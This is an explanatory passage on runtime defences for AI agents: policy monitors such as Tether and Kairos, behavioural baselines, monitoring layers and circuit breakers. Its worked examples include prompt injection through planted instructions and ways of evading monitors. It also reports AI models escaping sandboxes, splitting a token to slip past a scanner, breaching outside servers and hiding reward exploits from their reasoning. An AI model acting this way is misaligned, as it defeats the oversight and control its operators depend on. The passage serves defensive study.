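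Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But the design depends heavily on the approver, because legitimate and hostile requests to widen the policy arrive in the same way.

### Tether

These systems assume that the kernel knows what each tool does. It can't be sure what a shell command does, because the command may start a script. In November 2026, a team at Google DeepMind and Google addressed this with Tether, a monitor for agents that work in a terminal. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three commands.

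A company keeps its server inventory in a file that the agent may read but must not send outside the company. The agent may upload a separate status report to GitHub. At the start, the inventory is labelled Sensitive and the report is labelled Public. One rule permits an upload only if the file is labelled Public.

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
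| 1. Upload the report to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a Cedar rule that permits uploads of the report to GitHub would allow both.

Tether keeps one label for each file and one for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen. Call the context label T and the label of a file f σ(f), and let ⊔ stand for the stricter of two labels. The main update rules are then short:

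| Action | What changes |
|---|---|
| Read file f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy file f over file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ the label of g's folder |
| Upload file f | Nothing, but the policy can check T and σ(f) first |

Copying the inventory doesn't change T because the model never reads the contents, so the agent can move the inventory around and still upload unrelated files. If it prints the inventory on the screen, T becomes Sensitive, and so does every file the agent writes from then on. The fuller version of the upload rule also checks T, so the agent can no longer upload even a harmless report to GitHub. The policy never lowers T during the session.

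Another approach, used by Dogwood, a rule language from Brooker's team at AWS, is to log past actions and write rules about the log. Sistla and colleagues show that a Dogwood rule can catch the copy in the example, but an agent that copies the inventory through a temporary file evades it. Catching two copies takes a second rule, and catching three takes a third. With m ways to copy a file, a chain of j copies has mʲ forms, so two ways of copying and up to five copies would require 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 patterns. A catch-all rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that would also block harmless files. With labels, one rule covers a chain of any length. This comparison rests on worked examples, because Sistla and colleagues could not run Dogwood on their test sets.

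#### The trial run

Tether finds out what a command does by running it in isolation first. The command can read the real files, but its writes go to a disposable layer on top of them. Tether records the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel to open, read or write something. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates these records into eleven kinds of action, including those in the table above, and checks each one against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

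The translation errs on the strict side. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if their contents are unrelated. Schneider's result makes this kind of stricter substitute necessary.

#### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. The researchers proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged.

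They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in their tests, which hold for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if the run starts without any. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. These guarantees go much further than what Dobrin and Chmiel proved about their kernel, because they cover what the agent can achieve over a whole run.

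But the guarantees cover only the eleven kinds of action, not the step that derives them from system calls. If the tracer misses a way to copy a file, the proofs apply to an incomplete record of what happened. Sistla and colleagues tested this step with automatically generated scripts that moved data by many mechanisms. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

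#### Test results

The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software work on simulated production services. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
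| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider those 57 refusals correct. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

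These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team ran the policy on benchmark traces and revised rules that blocked too much. A company writing its first policy would likely see more false alarms.

The 100% also covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The team excluded runs with background processes or database operations, and runs they could not replay faithfully. They also excluded purely semantic attacks, such as a malicious change to code that the agent had permission to edit, which do not change any label in a way that would reveal them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need a judgement about content. A stricter policy could catch many of the rest by banning background processes and database access, but many ordinary programming tasks need both.

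On the same runs, they also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. It caught 91.6% of attacks with 9.7% false alarms. Given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% with 3.5% false alarms, slightly below Tether's 4.7% overall. The selection of runs favoured Tether because it left out the semantic cases, which a model can at least attempt. But Auto Mode could not determine what a script would do from the command that started it, and its verdicts could change from one run to the next.

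### Kairos

Tether holds an action for the length of one command. Kairos, which Hempel, Loose and colleagues presented in October (*KAIROS*, 2026), can hold one while the agent takes further steps. In their example, an agent setting up a software project reads an online guide that an attacker controls. The guide includes an instruction to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Refusing every such hook would break many legitimate projects, so Kairos holds the hook and lets the agent continue as if the installation had gone through. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks the attempt, and Kairos uses that evidence to discard the hook.

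The agent runs unmodified inside a small virtual machine, and the monitor sits outside it. Every file change and network request has to pass the monitor, whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. For each one, the policy asks three questions in order:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a source the operator has declared trusted? Other values need not. A summary of an email properly contains the email's text.
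3. May the data in it go to that destination?

Kairos releases the action if the second and third answers are yes, and otherwise defers the decision. For example, a request to an address in the user's instructions would go out at once, while the same request to an address found in an email would wait.

Kairos holds different types of action in different ways. It stages file changes in a copy that only the agent sees. It stalls requests that would change something on an outside service, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so the agent can carry on. It cannot do this with requests to fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer. This is the email problem that Ligatti and colleagues described. Kairos must therefore decide whether to allow these requests before they are sent.

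A separate decider settles the deferred actions. It can be a person or, as in the tests, a language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the sequence of events and the origin of each value. It can only release or refuse what the policy has deferred, so it can never overturn the policy's refusals. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the action. The agent then gets a notice that the action did not happen, but its context still contains the stand-in reply, because Kairos cannot rewind the memory of an agent it does not control.

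#### What holding adds

Hempel and colleagues ran several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and no person available to approve anything.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing everything doubtful | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without an attack. The third row is the best evidence for holding actions. With the same policy but no option to wait, the agent completed half as many tasks and was not measurably safer. The policy alone released 83% of actions in the ordinary runs, so the decider had to rule on only a minority, and it wrongly refused one.

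The difference between 85.1% and 82.7% probably means nothing, since each configuration ran only once. Progent's 11.5% is much worse than the 1.0% its developers reported, which shows how much such figures depend on the test set-up. AgentDojo's tools are simulations, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos to them through an adapter. Their experiment measured the policy and the decider but did not test the virtual machine.

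Waiting hurts performance more in open-ended work, where each step depends on what the agent has just learned. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued after one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued after two or more kept 62%.

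### Labels that restrict too much

Hempel and colleagues share critics' objection that, under label tracking, one untrusted document can contaminate everything after it. They argue that if an agent's whole context inherits a web page's label, a monitor may refuse to add a summary of that page to a local file, even though the user asked for it.

Sistla and colleagues reply that finer tracking solves much of the problem, which is why copying a file in Tether does not affect the agent's context. They concede that it cannot solve the rest, because a search that opens a secret file looks the same in the system calls as one that uses its contents. They call this a fundamental limitation of their method.

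Kairos instead records the values the agent has received from trusted and sensitive sources and looks for the same values in outgoing actions, without passing labels through the model. This restricts the agent far less, but it would miss a password that the agent encoded before sending. Hempel and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a hijacked agent follows the planted instructions without deliberately disguising the data.

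That assumption is reasonable for many prompt injections, although an attacker could ask the agent to encode what it sends. It is much less reasonable for a rogue agent that is trying to avoid detection. Kairos would still route every action through the monitor, but the monitor might release the wrong ones. Tether is stronger here because its labels follow the program that read the file, so encoding the contents makes no difference. This labelling also led to its 17 false alarms from broad searches.

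### A decider that can be misled

Kairos's decider has to read untrusted content to judge an action, so an attacker can write text aimed at the decider as well as the agent. Hempel and colleagues answer that the damage is limited, because a misled decider can release only an action that the policy has deferred, never one that a rule forbids. They also report that attack success with the decider differed from the strict configuration, which doesn't use it, by no more than the normal variation between runs. Trusting the decider therefore did not measurably reduce security on AgentDojo.

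However, AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the defence. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos and 52.4% without a defence. Those that got past Kairos exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The decider treated the attacker's text in the document as part of what the user had authorised.

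Hempel and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew the decider well could do better than this. They suggest showing the decider untrusted content only as restricted, typed data, such as a date or an amount, and expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Their test policies also contained no outright bans, because bans written with the benchmark's attacks in mind would have been certain to block those attacks. The 8.8% was therefore measured on a decider without its main backstop. The shop would have outright bans, perhaps on any export of the customer table, and could leave the decider to settle less serious questions, such as whether the refund agent may write to a new address that a customer has mentioned.

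## The case for learning what each agent normally does

A ban works only against a danger that somebody has thought of. The shop can forbid exports of the customer table because a leak would be an obvious disaster, but it can't write a rule for every way of handling refunds badly. Suppose its policy kernel checks that each refund matches a real order. The refund agent normally turns down one request in four, because the return period has ended or the complaint makes no sense. After a manager tells it to clear the queue, it approves everything. The rules permit all of these refunds, and labels don't help because no sensitive data moves, so the shop can detect the problem only by noticing that the agent has stopped refusing requests.

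Supporters of behavioural baselines argue that an agent with a narrow job does much the same things every day, so software can learn the pattern from its logs and flag departures. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *TraceAegis* for a system that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls. They say that writing comprehensive rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

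### From user profiles to system calls

Dorothy Denning's classic paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) rests on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a computer's weaknesses has to use it abnormally. Someone guessing passwords produces a burst of failed logins, and someone using a stolen account may log in at odd hours. The model therefore keeps a profile of how each user or class of users normally uses the system.

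One version of the profile stores the mean and standard deviation of a count and flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, such values can make up at most 1/d² of the total, whatever the distribution, which is one in sixteen when d = 4. If the shop's agent averages 60 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 8, this rule flags a day with more than 92, without anyone having to set a refund limit in advance.

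People change their habits, so their profiles are hard to keep accurate. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead, because a program that runs with administrator rights has a limited and fairly stable range of behaviour. They recorded the order of each program's system calls, but not the arguments or timing.

The method slides a short window along the record and stores in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. In the paper's example, the normal record has eight calls and the window covers the next three calls after each one. Replacing one call in the middle creates four pairs that are not in the database, out of a possible 18, so the mismatch rate is 22%.

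The database for the mail program sendmail was built from 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries. Attacks and other events were then compared with this record of normal behaviour.

| Event | Mismatches, window of 11 |
|---|---|
| Attack that appends a message to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack through the system log, four variants | 1.7% to 5.3% |
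| Attack on the printing program | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 2.3% |

All the attacks scored above zero, but the forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, scored far higher than the mail-alias attack. The score measures how unusual an event is, which is only loosely related to how harmful it is. Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss an intruder who steals a file without causing unusual calls, and one who uses somebody else's account.

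They expected the method to work because a program's code is fixed and makes its system calls at fixed places. That reasoning applies poorly to an agent, because the model chooses each call afresh. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a clinic agent handling a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort can normally consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order.

Their system, TraceAegis, deals with this by sorting tools into levels. Tools on the same level can be called in any order, but a run that calls a lower-level tool too early is abnormal. A separate check on meaning catches runs whose order is normal but whose content is wrong, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on their own benchmark, which covers a clinic and a purchasing department. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96,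 where 1 would mean no missed anomalies and no false alarms. Both jobs are narrow, and a general office assistant would be much harder to profile.

### What a baseline records

A baseline for the refund agent might cover six features.

| Feature | Normal for the refund agent | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read mail, look up order, refund, reply | Bulk export |
| Order of calls | Look-up before 39 of 40 refunds | Look-up before 12 of 40 |
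| Volume | About 60 refunds a day | 200 in an afternoon |
| Destinations | Only people who wrote in | A new outside address |
| Timing | Refunds follow incoming mail | Refunds while no mail arrives |
| Refused calls | One or two a week | Three in one run |

The baseline should include refused calls because an agent that keeps trying after the policy kernel blocks it is either confused or looking for a way round the policy.

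An operator can learn an agent's normal behaviour from logs at a gateway. TraceAegis uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, so the operator doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that another detector, MindGuard, reaches 94% to 99% average precision against poisoned tools, but MindGuard has to read the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that a company renting it usually cannot see.

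The recording period should cover the regular cycles of the job. A month would include the end-of-month rush but not the returns after Christmas. Forrest and colleagues had a useful test, which was to stop when new patterns had almost ceased to appear. In their sendmail data, that took about 3,000 calls.

The shop also has to choose between one baseline per agent and one per group. Five refund agents with the same instructions build up history five times as fast if the shop pools their logs, but pooling hides differences between them, for instance if one agent handles only furniture. Comparing the five with each other helps when one goes wrong but not when a model update changes all five at once, so the shop also needs to compare them with their past behaviour.

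### Triples of calls

A simple sequence baseline lists every group of three consecutive calls that occurs in normal work. Take three ordinary runs:

- Refund: read mail, look up order, refund, reply.
- Rejected claim: read mail, look up order, reply.
- Customer with two orders: read mail, look up order, look up order, refund, reply.

These contain five different triples:

1. read mail, look up order, refund
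2. look up order, refund, reply
3. read mail, look up order, reply
4. read mail, look up order, look up order
5. look up order, look up order, refund

In case A, the hijacked agent reads the mail, looks up the order, exports the customer table, mails it to an outside address and replies to the customer. That run has three triples:

1. read mail, look up order, export
2. look up order, export, mail to outsider
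3. export, mail to outsider, reply

None of them is on the list, so the mismatch rate is 100%.

A more careful attacker can keep to triples already on the list. If the normal record also includes a customer who asked about three orders and got a reply, the list gains "look up, look up, look up" and "look up, look up, reply". A planted instruction could then have the agent look up fifty strangers' orders and paste them all into its reply, and every triple would be familiar. The number of look-ups would reveal the attack, which is a good reason to record several features.

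Case B gets through for another reason. About one refund in forty normally happens without a look-up in the same run, perhaps because the customer is writing for the second time, so "read mail, refund, reply" is already on the list. The list doesn't record how rare that sequence is.

### Surprise

A sequence model adds the missing frequencies. It estimates the probability P of each call given what came before, and the surprise of a call is

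s(aₜ) = −log₂ P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the current call and aₜ₋₁ the one before it. A model can also look further back. The unit is bits, and each extra bit means the call was half as likely. Averaging s over all the calls in a run gives the run a single score.

The probabilities come from counting. If call b followed call a in n(a,b) of n(a) cases, and k different calls could have come next, then

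P(b | a) = (n(a,b) + 1) / (n(a) + k)

The added 1 keeps a call that has never occurred from having zero probability and infinite surprise. Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 mails and counts five possible next calls.

| Call after reading a mail | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 800 | 0.797 | 0.3 bits |
| Reply | 185 | 0.185 | 2.4 bits |
| Refund | 15 | 0.016 | 6.0 bits |
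| Export customer table | 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| Read another mail | 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

A threshold of 8 bits flags the export at once. It doesn't flag a refund without a look-up, which is right because 15 of those occurred in normal work. Lowering the threshold to 5 bits would flag all 15 and annoy the reviewers. A steady run of these refunds matters a great deal, even though a single one means very little.

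### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published a test for this kind of problem in 1954, for use in industrial inspection. It adds up weak evidence until the total is strong enough to act on.

The shop first sets two rates. Normally the agent skips the look-up for 2.5% of refunds, and the shop wants to know if that rises to 25%. Each refund then changes a running total by the logarithm of how much better the bad rate explains it than the normal rate:

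- Look-up skipped: ln(0.25 / 0.025) = +2.30
- Look-up done: ln(0.75 / 0.975) = −0.26

The total never falls below zero, so a long spell of good behaviour cannot build up credit. Written out, with xₜ for the latest refund, p₁ for the bad rate and p₀ for the normal one:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)])

The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h. With h = 7, an agent that has begun to cut corners might produce this record:

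| Refund | Look-up | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Done | 0 |
| 3 | Skipped | 2.30 |
| 4 to 7 | Done | 1.25 |
| 8 | Skipped | 3.56 |
| 9 and 10 | Done | 3.03 |
| 11 | Skipped | 5.33 |
| 12 and 13 | Done | 4.81 |
| 14 | Skipped | 7.11, alarm |

By then, four unchecked refunds worth at most $1,996 in total have gone out. An agent that stopped looking up orders altogether would also trip the alarm on its fourth refund.

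The threshold h controls the false alarm rate. If refunds are independent, a normal agent will average at least eʰ refunds between false alarms, or at least about 1,100 for h = 7. At 60 refunds a day, that is at most about one false alarm every 18 days on average. Whether most alarms are real also depends on how often real trouble occurs.

Less distinctive behaviour takes longer to catch. Suppose the agent that stopped refusing requests normally refuses 25% of them, and the shop wants to know if that falls to 5%. Each approval then adds only 0.24, and it takes 30 approvals in a row to pass 7. The test can also miss a change smaller than the one it is tuned to detect. If an agent skips one look-up in ten, its total rises by 2.30 for the skip and falls by 0.26 for each of the other nine, so it has no tendency to rise overall. The shop could run a second total tuned to a smaller change, though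 it would take longer to raise an alarm.

### New agents, new models and bad examples

A new agent has no history to learn from. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour in two ways: by putting a program through as many of its normal uses as possible, and by tracing it in live use. The first method suits a new agent. The shop can feed it a few thousand old customer emails in a copy of its systems, where no real money is refunded, and use the recorded behaviour as a starting baseline. It can then send every large refund to a person until live traffic has confirmed the pattern.

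An agent's behaviour can change abruptly when its model is replaced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results to GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. A baseline of the older models' refused calls would have correctly flagged the new one. But a harmless update, such as one that makes the agent look up every order twice, could set off the same alarm.

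The remedy is to tie each baseline to a particular model, prompt and set of tools, run old emails through the new version, and have someone read the differences before switching. Forrest and colleagues did something similar, rebuilding their database for each variant of the operating system and mail configuration. A baseline that updates itself continuously is less work, but if the agent changes slowly, the baseline will change with it, so the cumulative-sum test should compare the agent with a frozen copy of the baseline.

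A baseline can also treat bad behaviour as normal. If the shop records its first month just after the manager's instruction to clear the queue, skipped look-ups become normal. TraceAegis is especially vulnerable to this because new runs can add to the relations it has learned but never remove any, so one bad run in the learning data would stay acceptable until somebody rebuilt the model. The shop can check the learning runs against its written rules and drop any that broke one. It can also count a pattern as normal only if it occurs with many different customers, so that a single attacker can't make it normal by writing in repeatedly. A fault that every agent has had since its first day will still look normal, and only a rule or a person can catch it.

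### ProbGuard

A baseline can also be used to estimate where a run is heading. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe.

The software then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard applies the add-one correction described above to its estimates, but gives no weight to impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. It uses these estimates to calculate the chance that a run in the current state will never reach an unsafe one.

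If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. In the stove example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chance of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, giving the rule, the current state and the evidence.

In tests with household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. A warning is only more text in the prompt, so the agent can ignore it, and a hijacked agent may well do so.

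Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation, but how early it did so depended heavily on the threshold. In one red-light scenario, the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation at a threshold of 0.5 and 15 seconds before it at 0.7.

ProbGuard comes with a proof that, with enough recorded runs, its estimated probability will lie within a chosen margin of the true one. The driving tests used 30 runs per scenario, well below what the proof requires. The proof also covers only the agent that produced the recordings, and ProbGuard does not update its estimates during use, so a change of model would make them less reliable. Someone must still list the bad outcomes in advance, but that list is usually shorter than a list of the actions that might lead to them.

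### From a score to a verdict

A score does nothing until some component acts on it. In Microsoft's specification, the harness can pass the score to the policy kernel as an annotation. A Rego policy could then send larger refunds to a person while the cumulative total is high:

```
package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

calm if input.annotations.baseline.total <= 7

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
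  valid_refund
  calm
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  valid_refund
  input.policy_target.value.amount <= 50
} else := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  valid_refund
}
```

Here "valid_refund" stands for the checks against the order record. If the monitoring software crashes and produces no score, "calm" does not hold and refunds above $50 go to a person. A condition written instead as "escalate if the total is above 7" would allow those refunds whenever the score was missing.

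The score can only make this policy stricter. A refund that fails the order check stays forbidden however normal the agent looks. If the score could also loosen the policy, an attacker could gain extra permissions by having the agent imitate its usual work for a while.

The response can also be gradual. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built an extension to the Linux kernel that slows a program down when its sequences of system calls become unusual. The shop could likewise delay each refund by a minute once the total passes 3 and by ten minutes once it passes 5. A false alarm would then mean a short wait for customers.

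Some products leave the decision to block an agent to a person. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a gateway in which one policy flags an agent and another blocks it, but only after someone reviews the flag. Both policies must identify the agent by the same field in its login token, or the block will miss the flagged agent. MuleSoft's detectors use built-in definitions and written prompts, so they don't learn what a particular agent normally does. If the operator adds no detection rules, the gateway forwards every request and detects nothing.

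### Monitors that read the whole run

Counts and sequences leave out most of what an agent writes. OpenAI gives an example from its long-running model, which was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner, and a monitor that read the whole run could have caught it.

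Such a monitor judges an agent by its instructions and by general descriptions of misconduct, whereas a baseline compares the agent with its own past behaviour. A capable model that reads everything an agent does is expensive to run, so OpenAI screens everything cheaply and investigates only what looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes what each one does.

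| Layer | What runs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The wider history, with its own code running in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

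The probes err towards false alarms, because a later layer can dismiss a false alarm but can't catch a case it never receives. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample is better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. If the probes miss a certain behaviour every time, one occurrence has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, while 45 occurrences give a 90% chance that at least one does. Frontier training runs and OpenAI's own use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

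OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. At that rate, a shop that spends $1,000 a month on its agent's model would pay about $200 more. But it could not copy the whole system, because probes need access to the model's internal activity. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for selected outside customers, and its human reviewers do not routinely see those customers' flagged cases.

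OpenAI tested the system by replaying a real incident. In July 2026, agents running on one of its internal research models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident, using what it knew about it. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in those evaluations, so much of the improvement may come from switching monitoring on.

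A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which look up websites' network addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, although nobody had prepared the system for this escape. One detection cannot show how many escapes went unnoticed.

In an earlier replay of a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had misbehaved, OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but it did not give a rate. It judged every miss to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

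Training can also weaken monitors that read a model's reasoning, by teaching the model to leave things out of it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while keeping this out of their reasoning. To avoid encouraging concealment, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample. A count of skipped look-ups is much cruder than a model reading the whole run, but an agent can't lower the count by leaving things out of its reasoning.

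## The case for assuming failure and stopping the agent fast

Kairos let 2.7% of attacks through on AgentDojo. That is a good result for a defence, but anyone can email the shop a hundred times. If each email had an independent 2.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an email that failed yesterday will probably fail today. But attackers also learn from their failures, and AutoDojo's rewritten instructions got past Kairos about three times as often.

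Some designers therefore assume that a harmful action will eventually get past every check, whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake causes it. They decide in advance how much damage they will let one agent do, and try to stop it as soon as possible after the first sign of trouble. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, George Kurtz, whose security company CrowdStrike sells a kill switch for agents, compares such controls to airbags, which a car needs even if its designers did everything right.

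### Circuit breakers in ordinary software

Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularised the circuit breaker among programmers. The breaker is meant for a program that calls a service which has stopped responding. Each call may wait 30 seconds before giving up, the waiting calls pile up, and soon the caller fails as well. A breaker between the two counts the failures. Its three states take their names from the electrical device, in which a closed circuit carries current.

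| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and records whether it worked | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses it at once | After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets one or a few probe calls through | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

Most breakers count events over a rolling window, such as the last ten seconds or the last hour. By default, Netflix's Hystrix library opened the breaker if at least 20 calls had arrived in the last ten seconds and at least half of them had failed. The 20-call minimum prevented a single failed call from cutting off the service when traffic was low.

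A circuit breaker for an AI agent protects services from the caller, whereas Nygard's breaker protects the caller from a broken service. An agent's dangerous calls usually succeed (all of Knight Capital's disastrous trades were valid), so the breaker has to count successful actions as well as errors.

A successful probe call is also weaker evidence of recovery for an agent than for a service. A service that answers a probe is probably working again, but a hijacked agent may handle one customer's refund correctly and return to the attacker's instructions with the next email. Somebody should therefore investigate before the breaker closes, rather than letting it close automatically after one good refund.

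### Triggers for the refund agent

The shop could set a separate limit on each kind of behaviour that might cost it something.

| What the breaker counts | Limit | Trouble it could stop | Innocent event that could trip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused calls | 3 in a day | A hijacked agent trying ways round the policy kernel | A badly written new rule |
| Refunds | 20 in an hour | An agent rushing to clear the queue | A product recall |
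| Money refunded | $2,000 in a day | A few large refunds | Four or five returned televisions |
| Customer records read | 40 in an hour | An agent collecting strangers' orders | A backlog on Monday morning |
| Requests to the model | 100 in one run | An agent stuck in a loop | One very long complaint |
| Irreversible writes | None without approval | Deletion of the order database | A planned clean-up |

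The limit on refused calls lowers a persistent attacker's chance of success. If every failed attempt ends in a refused call and the third refusal stops the agent, the attacker has to succeed within three tries. The chance of that is 1 − 0.973³, or about 8%, compared with 94% over a hundred tries. The count has to carry over from one email to the next, or an attacker could start afresh with each message.

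The same limit lets anyone close the refund desk by sending three hostile emails. The shop can reduce this problem by freezing the sender's case at the first refusal and requiring a person's approval for other refunds after the third, so that honest customers still get their money.

A circuit breaker that counts actions cannot stop a single action that does all the damage. The agent on Replit destroyed a database with one deletion, which a breaker with any limit above zero would have allowed. A limit of zero is in effect a rule for the policy kernel, which has to refuse the deletion, hold it or ask a person.

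### A cap of twenty refunds an hour

The policy kernel and the breaker depend on each other to limit refund losses. The kernel keeps each refund below $500 and the breaker opens after 20 refunds within an hour, so the loss stays below $10,000 an hour, whatever the detector misses. In case B, the agent would stop after 20 refunds of $499, and the loss would be $9,980 instead of $99,800.

Nobody has to notice anything for this to work. But the figure holds only if the shop builds the counter correctly.

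If the counter resets on the hour, the agent could issue 20 refunds at 9:58 and 20 more at 10:01, for a loss of almost $20,000 in three minutes. A rolling window avoids this. The breaker also has to count each refund before the payment goes out, or fifty simultaneous requests could all go through while the count is still 19. The counter belongs in front of the refund system, where it covers every agent that can issue refunds. If five agents each had their own allowance, one planted instruction that reached all of them could cost nearly $50,000 an hour.

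The breaker must also stay open until a person has looked into the cause. If it only paused the agent until the next hour, the loss could approach $240,000 in a day.

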